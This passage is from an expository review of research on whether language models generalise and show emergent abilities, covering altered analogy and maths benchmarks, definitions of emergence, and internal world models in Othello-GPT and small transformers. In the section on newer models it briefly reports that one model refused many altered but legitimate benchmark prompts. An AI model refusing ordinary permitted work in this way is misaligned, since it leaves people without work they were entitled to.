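Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, which is evidence that the models' skill was partly general. But when the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%.

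The story problems contained a possible shortcut, because the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence and a solver could choose it without following the causes and effects. When Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The order of the answers had a clearer effect on GPT-4, which got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way.

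### Whether the models only failed to count

Webb and colleagues answered the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting through a list. In the shuffled item above, *b f z t* occupies positions 6 to 9, and the example replaces the letter at position 9 with the one at position 10. The second string occupies positions 21 to 24, so its last letter must be replaced with the one at position 25, which is *s*.

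To test this explanation, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote code to look up the positions of the letters. It solved 40 of 60 items when the rule involved moving one place along the alphabet, and 30 of 60 when it involved moving two. People did about as well, and GPT-4 without code did much worse. The result was nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so the model had not memorised the items.

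Many of GPT-4's errors also followed a reasonable rule. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule sorts the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules give different answers for the next string. Alternative rules of this kind accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

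Some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning rather than from counting, however. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. Their best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten items that required extending a sequence by two places. GPT-4 used code to measure the gap between letters on only one of the ten, and that was the only one it got right.

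Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver only has to understand what "next" means in the given alphabet, and doesn't need to know that *p* is the 21st letter. GPT-4 seemed to understand this, because it was right every time they asked it directly for the next letter in an altered alphabet. They also object that code turns an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, which defeats the purpose of altering it.

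Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Difficulty with counting does not, on its own, clearly explain why GPT-4 failed items that required only the next letter, or why it did so much worse when the empty cell in a grid was moved. It is also unclear how code helped if GPT-4 could not reason by analogy outside familiar material. Code can look up a position, but the model still had to identify what had changed in the first string and make the same change to the second.

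### The same test in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used:

| | Rule moves one place | Rule moves two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
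| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

In the earlier study, people averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. All but one of these models scored higher, so the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. The scores also vary too widely for one claim about generality to cover all language models.

Scores on some types of item were far below the averages. On two-place items that required correcting a wrong letter in a sequence, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may have followed a reasonable alternative rule. When GPT-4 with code attempted ten such items in 2024, it never gave the intended answer, but each of its answers fitted another valid rule.

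GPT-5.4's near-perfect score does not establish a general ability to reason by analogy, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. They used one shuffled alphabet and six kinds of change. The problems had also been public for about three years, so the model may have been trained on them. Using new alphabets would be an easy way to check for this, and problems that combine several changes would be a harder test of generality.

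### School mathematics with new numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. In a further set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

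In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models, including these five:

| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
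|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models do not reason logically but try to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data. They gave the models a problem containing an irrelevant clause, along with eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. These examples should have made the right steps obvious, but some of the stronger models did not regain their lost accuracy, although several weaker ones improved.

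Mirzadeh and colleagues' weaker evidence is that scores fall when the names and numbers in the problems are changed. A model with an 87% chance of solving each problem will usually score between about 80% and 94% on a set of 100, so a fall of a few points may be due to chance. Their statistical test treats the score on the original problems as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the falls are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

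Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they accounted for the larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues no longer found a significant change for four of the eight.

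A drop in score that is not statistically significant may still be real, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. For 21 of the 25 original models, the score on the original problems was at the high end of the range of scores on the altered sets. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 models were tested on the same original problems, which had smaller numbers than the altered ones.

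Długosz and colleagues also changed the prompts to find out why the affected models failed. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it wrote a program and left the calculation to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than with the method. Gemma 2B improved when its prompt separated the known quantities from the solution, so it may have been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns. They had already set aside the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not apply to that part of the study they criticized.

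The content of the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp must have misled the models, because the drops in accuracy are far too large to be chance and the added length doesn't explain them. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), adding a harmless sentence with no digits to each problem lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the problems, so nobody knows how much of the fall is specific to models. Some of the clauses are ambiguous. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation. Two OpenAI models subtracted the donated items first, and a pupil who expects every fact in a problem to matter might do the same.

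### How newer models handle altered problems

These scores are from 2024, and the best models have changed a great deal since. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, and altered their text without changing the mathematics. For example, it reversed the order of the words or alternated the words of two problems. The prompts told the model how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well as before. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score without showing that it was worse at the mathematics. Among five open models, average accuracy fell by up to 54%.

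Recovering the text of an altered problem is an extra task, so Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. Their earlier working seemed to interfere with later answers. Decoding an altered problem also adds working to the context, so this interference may account for some of the 54%. These models could do the mathematics, but not reliably under those conditions.

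Irrelevant information also causes problems for models that use software tools. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested such models and found that, in most scenarios, reasoning models coped worse with irrelevant or misleading information than other models did. The paper's analysis suggests that the reasoning models tended to invent explanations that made this information seem sensible.

Even so, the broad conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew, that models only reproduce the steps of familiar solutions, has not held up. Models have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which requires more than that. The narrower finding, that a model can solve a problem and then fail when someone adds an irrelevant fact to it, does not depend on the broad conclusion.

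### Extending series from physical systems

Some of the best evidence for generality comes from a task that looks very unlike ordinary text. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave language models long series of numbers and measured how well they predicted the next value. The models had trained on text, and the researchers did not fine-tune them for the task. One series came from the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic behaviour:

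next value = 3.9 × current value × (1 − current value)

Starting from 0.5, the formula gives 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and 0.869. The series looks random, although each value determines the next. With enough of a series in the prompt, the models accurately estimated the probabilities of moving from one value to the next, whether the series was regular, chaotic or partly random. Their error fell roughly as a power law as the series got longer, much as loss falls with scale during training.

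Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical of most claims that language models generalise, but they count this as some evidence that the models can. A chaotic series seldom repeats itself exactly, so a model cannot predict it just by finding an earlier copy and continuing from there.

However, the model may not have worked out the formula. It could instead find earlier values close to the current one and predict something close to what followed them. That method works on many kinds of series, so it would still be a general ability, but a different one from working out the formula. A prompt that left out part of the range could help distinguish the two. If it showed only what follows values above 0.3, the closest examples would be little help in predicting what follows 0.1, whereas the formula gives 0.351.

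## The view that emergence requires a simpler description inside the model

A model can continue a chaotic series by working out the formula behind it or by copying what followed similar values earlier, and it may predict equally well either way. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence depends on this kind of difference, which test scores do not reveal. In their view, researchers need more than a high score or a sudden rise to show emergence. They must also find a simpler description of what the network is doing that predicts its behaviour without tracking every parameter and activation.

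### Fluids and molecules

Fluids are their main example. A physicist who wanted to follow a gram of water molecule by molecule would need the position and momentum of about 3 × 10²² particles. Fluid dynamics replaces those numbers with a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and predicts the flow from them. Replacing many small-scale details with a few variables that still predict how a system behaves is called coarse-graining. It lets engineers build a bridge without quantum mechanics and economists forecast recessions, if imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker.

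Under this definition, an ability can be emergent even if it develops gradually, and a sudden appearance doesn't by itself make it emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does nothing useful until someone adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps only because the program is finished.

In physics, too, a sudden change is different from a new kind of behaviour. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, points out that water changes density abruptly when it boils, although liquid and gas differ only in degree. The right path of temperatures and pressures can turn one into the other with no abrupt change. Glasses, by contrast, gain new properties gradually as they cool. A jump in a test score therefore does little to establish that a model has gained a new kind of behaviour, even if the comparison with phase transitions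 is a good one.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex behaviour comes from many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the complexity comes largely from a complex environment. Evolution or learning extracts facts and rules from that environment and adjusts the parts individually.

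A claim of emergence needs more evidence for a trained network than for quartz, because the network's behaviour has an obvious alternative explanation. The voltage in quartz must come from how the atoms are organised, but a correct answer from a language model may show only that training adjusted billions of parameters until they reproduced a pattern in the text. In the extreme case, a network could store a separate response for every situation and behave perfectly without a simpler model of anything.

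How likely this is depends on what a model can learn from language. Krakauer and colleagues consider three possibilities: that text is a nearly complete description of the world, that it mirrors an inner language of thought, or that it works as a programming language, so that training on it installs programs in the network. They have no definitive evidence for any of these, but each would make a model's abilities less surprising.

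Knowledge-in systems can still be emergent. In a standard simulation of flocking, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near the group. The flock then steers around obstacles, and a few variables describe its motion. Researchers know the rules each bird follows, how the flock behaves and how the rules produce that behaviour. With a language model, they know the arithmetic each unit performs and the scores the model achieves, but seldom know how the arithmetic produces the scores.

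The theory is less clear about whether training counts against emergence. Krakauer and colleagues write that if extensive training "programs" a property into a system, they would hardly call it emergent. Yet their own examples of emergence include filters in the visual system, which evolution or learning produced, so training cannot rule out emergence. The objection to most claims of emergence in language models has to be that nobody has found the simpler description.

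### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

| Condition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation has a new description |
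| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and uses them |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of building blocks and encodes regularities by combining them |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help the system with different tasks |

Under scaling, they reject a candidate called double descent, in which a network's error on test data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all of its training data. But ordinary curve fitting can behave in the same way. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, and it may swing widely between them. With more coefficients, many curves fit the points, and the fitting procedure can produce a smoother one. The error falls again although nothing inside has reorganised, so the pattern is not evidence of emergence.

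Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard measured how variation in a network's weights was spread over different directions. Before the peak, the variation shrank exponentially from one direction to the next, and afterwards it followed a power law. If each direction has half the variation of the one before, the tenth has 1/512 as much as the first. Under a power law of 1/*k*, the tenth has a tenth as much. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the internal change accompanied better performance. However, the network was convolutional, a design used mainly for images, so the result is not evidence about language models.

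On criticality, they doubt that the jumps in language models' scores resemble phase transitions. A physicist who heats water changes one number, the temperature, whereas "scale", though plotted on a single axis, stands for billions of interacting parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both. It is also unclear whether abilities have distinct phases. They consider BERT's sudden learning of grammar a better candidate, because a new internal structure appeared as the loss dropped. They present it as emergence through scaling, although it happened during training, not as models grew.

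Krakauer and colleagues' main example of compression is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which they call only a possible case. The next condition involves a basis, a set of elements that can be combined to rebuild a whole range of data, as a screen makes millions of colours from red, green and blue light. Krakauer and colleagues find a few compelling examples of bases in neural networks, including units that represent abstractions in transformers, but say that relatively little is known about such structures in large language models.

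They weigh language models' ability to predict chaotic series, as evidence for generalisation, against the models' lower accuracy on altered versions of analogies and school mathematics problems. The evidence against generalisation has since weakened, because the best recent models do much better on the altered analogies.

The generalisation condition also fits badly with the rest of the theory. The other four mention a description, a representation or an internal set of building blocks, but a researcher could establish generalisation from behaviour alone. If meeting one condition were enough, behaviour alone could show emergence after all. The theory is consistent only if a simpler internal description is required and the five conditions are ways of finding one.

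### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Even a network that passes this test may have only an emergent capability. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergent intelligence" for a system that uses coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with small changes. Their example is the inverse square law, under which doubling the distance cuts an effect to a quarter. Physicists apply it to gravity, electric forces and sound. Such a system does "more with less" because it uses a few ideas to explain more and more. A calculator, which does "more with more", contains efficient methods for many functions but cannot adapt one into another.

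Krakauer and colleagues also expect intelligence to require few resources and be easy to pass on. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error. Both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People could also form this pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated the same thing in a language model. Models do take on new tasks after a sentence of instruction, which looks similar from outside, but researchers would still have to show that the instruction reorganises a model's activations in a comparable way.

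More recently, OpenAI's model found its unit distance proof by adapting the number system behind Erdős's grid. Reusing an old idea with a well-chosen change is close to the kind of analogy Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The proof does not show whether the model has a compact grasp of the idea, but it weakens their comparison of language models with calculators.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that the standard would exclude most human thinking. In a study by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. When they read the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 solved the problem.

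Human experts can be narrow too. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised patterns, or "more with more". Kilov also concludes that a machine made of millions of narrow modules, an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent too.

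The evidence on experts is a good reason not to treat the inverse square law as typical of human thought, though Kilov accepts the law as a real case of emergent intelligence. The tumour study is weaker evidence against Krakauer and colleagues' view. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of the solution in another. After a brief instruction, people could apply an old idea in a new setting, which is the ability Krakauer and colleagues consider distinctive. Kilov's argument is also about what to call intelligence, and it leaves open whether language models contain simpler descriptions of what they do.

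### Rival definitions

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that neural networks are already emergent systems in the scientific sense. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out from the individual neurons what the whole network will be able to do. Havlík compares this with cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. Often the only way to find the pattern after 1,000 steps is to run all 1,000. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls such behaviour weakly emergent. Training is also sensitive to its starting point. In one study, changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as choosing all of them again at random.

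On this view, scale, metrics and loss thresholds are secondary. Havlík points out that if developers had only ever built large models, they could not compare them with small ones, but the abilities would still exist. It also doesn't matter if an ability depends on examples in the prompt, because the whole network still has to process them.

Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that the internal workings matter more than the shape of a curve, but their tests for emergence are almost opposite. Havlík requires that nobody can derive the whole from its parts, while Krakauer and colleagues require a simpler theory that succeeds. Havlík's test is too easy to pass, because a network with random parameters is also hard to predict without running it. This difficulty therefore cannot explain what a trained network has gained.

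McKenzie uses a simpler criterion, calling a property emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. The shininess of gold is emergent because a single atom isn't shiny, but its mass is not, because it is the sum of the atoms' masses. By this standard, translation is emergent in any model that can translate, since no single neuron can. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) also takes a broad view, treating the search for unplanned behaviour in language models as arguably a science of complex systems already. These broad uses are legitimate, but they cover every ability a neural network has, so they cannot separate remarkable abilities from ordinary ones.

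For someone responsible for safety, it is more useful to know whether an ability will arrive without warning. CSET's example is that models could suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would leave less time to prepare. Claude Mythos Preview later made a leap of roughly this kind, and the people repairing the software did not need to know whether the model's skill had a compact description. Forecasters have had mixed success at giving such warning. In a competition CSET describes, researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022, but their forecasts for the following year were much more accurate.

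Unpredictability is a poor definition of emergence, however, because it depends on the observer. An ability would stop being emergent as soon as someone found a way to forecast it, even though the model had not changed.

### Whether a trained network could pass or fail

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence has no single accepted definition. McKenzie suggests that the word may be like "game", which covers activities with overlapping similarities but no one feature in common. People can therefore choose how to use the word, but their choice doesn't affect whether a short description predicts what a network does.

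A network that memorises 144 random answers, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 12, would fail this requirement. Since the answers follow no rule, no description of the network's behaviour is much shorter than the full list.

Now suppose the answers are sums on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A single rule, turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, gives the answers to all 144 sums. Nine o'clock is 270° and five o'clock is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, or two o'clock. Small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic can first memorise their examples and only much later start to solve new ones, a delay called grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how researchers can track the wave-like components of the new method before accuracy jumps. This case is a strong candidate for emergence under the view that it requires a simpler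 description inside the model.

The same text offers a definition that makes the test more precise. A capability is "mechanistically emergent" if

*A*ₛ = Φ(*H*ₛ) + an error that shrinks towards zero

where *s* is the scale of the model or the amount of training, *A*ₛ is its performance, and *H*ₛ is a mechanism inside it. The function Φ turns the state of the mechanism into a predicted score. As *s* grows, the mechanism must also settle into a form that differs in kind from the one in small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for four kinds of evidence:

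- a simple internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability;
- an experiment in which removing it removes the ability;
- an experiment in which putting it back restores the ability;
- a reduced mathematical model that predicts where the threshold lies.

Induction heads come close to meeting this requirement, given the removal experiments, the copied attention patterns and the formula for how long they take to form in a simplified transformer. But these results come from different models and cover simple skills. Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for an ability such as writing software.

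The fourth requirement also connects this definition with the practical one, because a reduced model that predicted the threshold for a dangerous ability would give developers the warning they need.

Krakauer and colleagues do not say how short a description has to be, or how much behaviour it must cover. A scaling law looks like coarse-graining because it predicts a model's loss from a few numbers, without using the values of individual parameters. The researchers who proposed one early version compared it with the ideal gas law. But a scaling law does not describe how a model adds or translates, so a network can have a simple description at one level and no known one at another. Krakauer and colleagues treat smooth scaling as a baseline and look for places where it breaks.

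Showing that a large language model has no simpler internal description is much harder than showing this for a network that memorised 144 random answers. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. This may mean that no short description exists, or that current tools cannot find it. Researchers can inspect every parameter of a language model but still lack most of the higher-level laws. Physicists were in the opposite position with heat, since they had useful laws before they could explain them with molecules.

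## The case that next-token prediction builds internal world models

If the world-model claim is true, next-token prediction may give a network the kind of simpler internal description that Krakauer and colleagues look for.

### What counts as a world model

In this debate, a world model is an internal state that the network uses to make its predictions and that tracks the state of whatever produces the text. For a game transcript, that is the position on the board. For a product review, it might be the writer's opinion of the product.

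Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this idea into conditions that researchers can test:

- A simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read the state of the world from the network's activations.
- No equally simple function can read it from the input, since the network would then have had nothing to learn.
- No equally simple function can read it from the output, since the task itself would then have forced the network to represent it.
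- Changing the internal state changes the output in the way the world model predicts.

They require more than accurate predictions, because a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of stored positions without modelling the game, but they do not require the network to simulate the results of possible actions.

One example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed this neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The network therefore both contained this information and used it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) treats containing information and using it as separate steps, testing the first with probes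 and the second with interventions.

### Why a lower loss should require one

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality." *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) makes this intuition more precise with a mathematical theory of prediction. One of its examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1, so the source might produce 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0.

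The hidden state is the source's position in this three-step cycle. Half the tokens are 0, so a predictor that ignores the context does best by giving each digit a probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A predictor that uses only the previous token can reduce this to 0.64. One that knows the position in the cycle can predict two of every three tokens with certainty and has to guess only the third, which reduces the average loss to 0.23.

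A good predictor also has to keep information that affects later tokens but not the next one. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, with an equal chance of starting at any point in the cycle. If the first two tokens are 0 1, the next token is random and the one after it is always 0. If the first two are 1 0, the source may be about to produce either the 0 or the 1 of its cycle, so the next token is again equally likely to be either digit. But the token after that is 1 if the next token is 0, and random if the next token is 1. A predictor that treated the two openings as equivalent would predict the next token equally well but later tokens less well.

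The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all they retain about the past in a single internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it might recompute the hidden state when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the conclusion as a hypothesis for transformers. The argument also applies to the best possible predictor, and a real network may not predict that well.

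Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that next-token training creates only weak pressure to merge a model's representations of situations that lead to the same future. They trained small transformers to find routes through networks of 100 points, which the models did with about 97% accuracy. They compared the models' activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. On random networks, partial routes with the same destination and the same next position had an average similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.01 for a baseline. Training the models to predict the next four tokens instead of one raised the similarity to 0.44.

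### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the claim is the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but a simpler board and rules than chess. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. The tokens are arbitrary symbols to an untrained network, which has no information about which squares are neighbours.

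Li and colleagues tested whether the network's almost perfect record of legal moves came from memorised transcripts. They trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been relying on memorisation. Some of its training games may have reached the same positions as the excluded games, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but the training data contained only moves, not boards.

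The probes had to classify each square as empty, black or white. A list of past moves shows which squares are full, but not their current colours, because a disc can flip several times. A probe with its own hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong on Othello-GPT, while the same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on a network with random parameters. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from a record of the moves, but the large gap in error rates suggests that Othello-GPT did most of that computation.

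The interventions tested whether the network used this internal board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black can legally play on the empty square because this traps the white discs. If the white disc beside the empty square turns black, a move there no longer traps anything in that row. When researchers make this change to the internal board, a network that uses the board should stop predicting the move, unless it traps discs in another direction.

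To make such a change, Li and colleagues took the activations for the latest move and adjusted them in small steps until the probe reported the new content of one square. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network partly restored the original board from activations they had not altered. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed:

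| | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 boards that cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The result in the second row is more impressive because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards, so the network cannot have learned responses to them from its training games. It still predicted moves that were legal on a board represented only in its activations.

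Li and colleagues also altered the squares of the network's internal board one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. This is further evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, though later studies found that it also relies on more limited rules.

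### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form, because their linear probes, which compute only weighted sums of activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and each player follows the same rule of trapping the opponent's discs between their own. It therefore records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

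The table shows the best accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report at any layer:

| Method | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common content of that square at that stage of the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A disc that belongs to the player to move is black on odd-numbered turns and white on even-numbered ones. A probe has to combine ownership with the turn to recover the disc's colour, and no weighted sum of the two can do this. This explains why the linear probes for colour failed even though the information was there.

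Linear structure also makes interventions much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers, the "mine" direction, to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, leaving an average of 0.02 errors. Because these directions came from the probe, the result closely links what the probe detects to what the network uses.

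*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" could read up to 99.5% of squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features, so the original result was not peculiar to one small network.

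### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but most text is consistent with more than one underlying situation. To predict such text well, a model needs a probability for each possible situation. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state, and their theory specifies what it should be after any sequence of tokens.

Their main test used an artificial source with three hidden states, which can be called the A, B and C states. At each step, the source stays in its current state with a probability of 90% and moves to each of the others with a probability of 5%. It then produces the letter of its new state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An ideal observer who knows these rules updates its beliefs after every letter:

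new probability of a state ∝ (probability that the source has moved to it or stayed in it) × (probability that this state produces the observed letter)

The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the three results so that they add up to 1. The first few updates are:

| Letters so far | A state | B state | C state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
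| A B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter moves the point by a fixed rule that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region near that letter's corner. Applying the three rules repeatedly, in every possible order, produces copies of the pattern inside copies of itself, so a plot of all possible beliefs is a fractal.

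Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of these letters, with no information about the hidden states. They then looked for a linear function that would turn the 64 activations in the last layer into the ideal observer's three probabilities. When they plotted the results for every possible input, they saw the predicted fractal.

A linear function with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce such a picture by chance, so they ran several controls. The fractal was absent early in training and formed gradually. The function still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

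This process has one weakness as a test, because its beliefs follow directly from the next-token probabilities. For instance, the probability that the next letter is A is

0.114 + 0.659 × (probability of the A state)

The network has to compute the three letter probabilities for its output, and the fractal could be just another view of them. If so, the fractal would not be an emergent world model by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

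A second process avoids the problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about where the process is in this cycle, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. If the network kept only what it needed to predict the next token, it would represent those beliefs identically. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of the beliefs. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

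The second experiment is therefore the better evidence that next-token training produces more than next-token information. However, no single layer contained the full pattern of these beliefs, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to find it. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

Both processes have only two or three tokens and at most five hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to ordinary language. A 2-billion-parameter model wrote about 100 million tokens of text while a program nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the same direction 95% of the time and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter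 model on the text alone.

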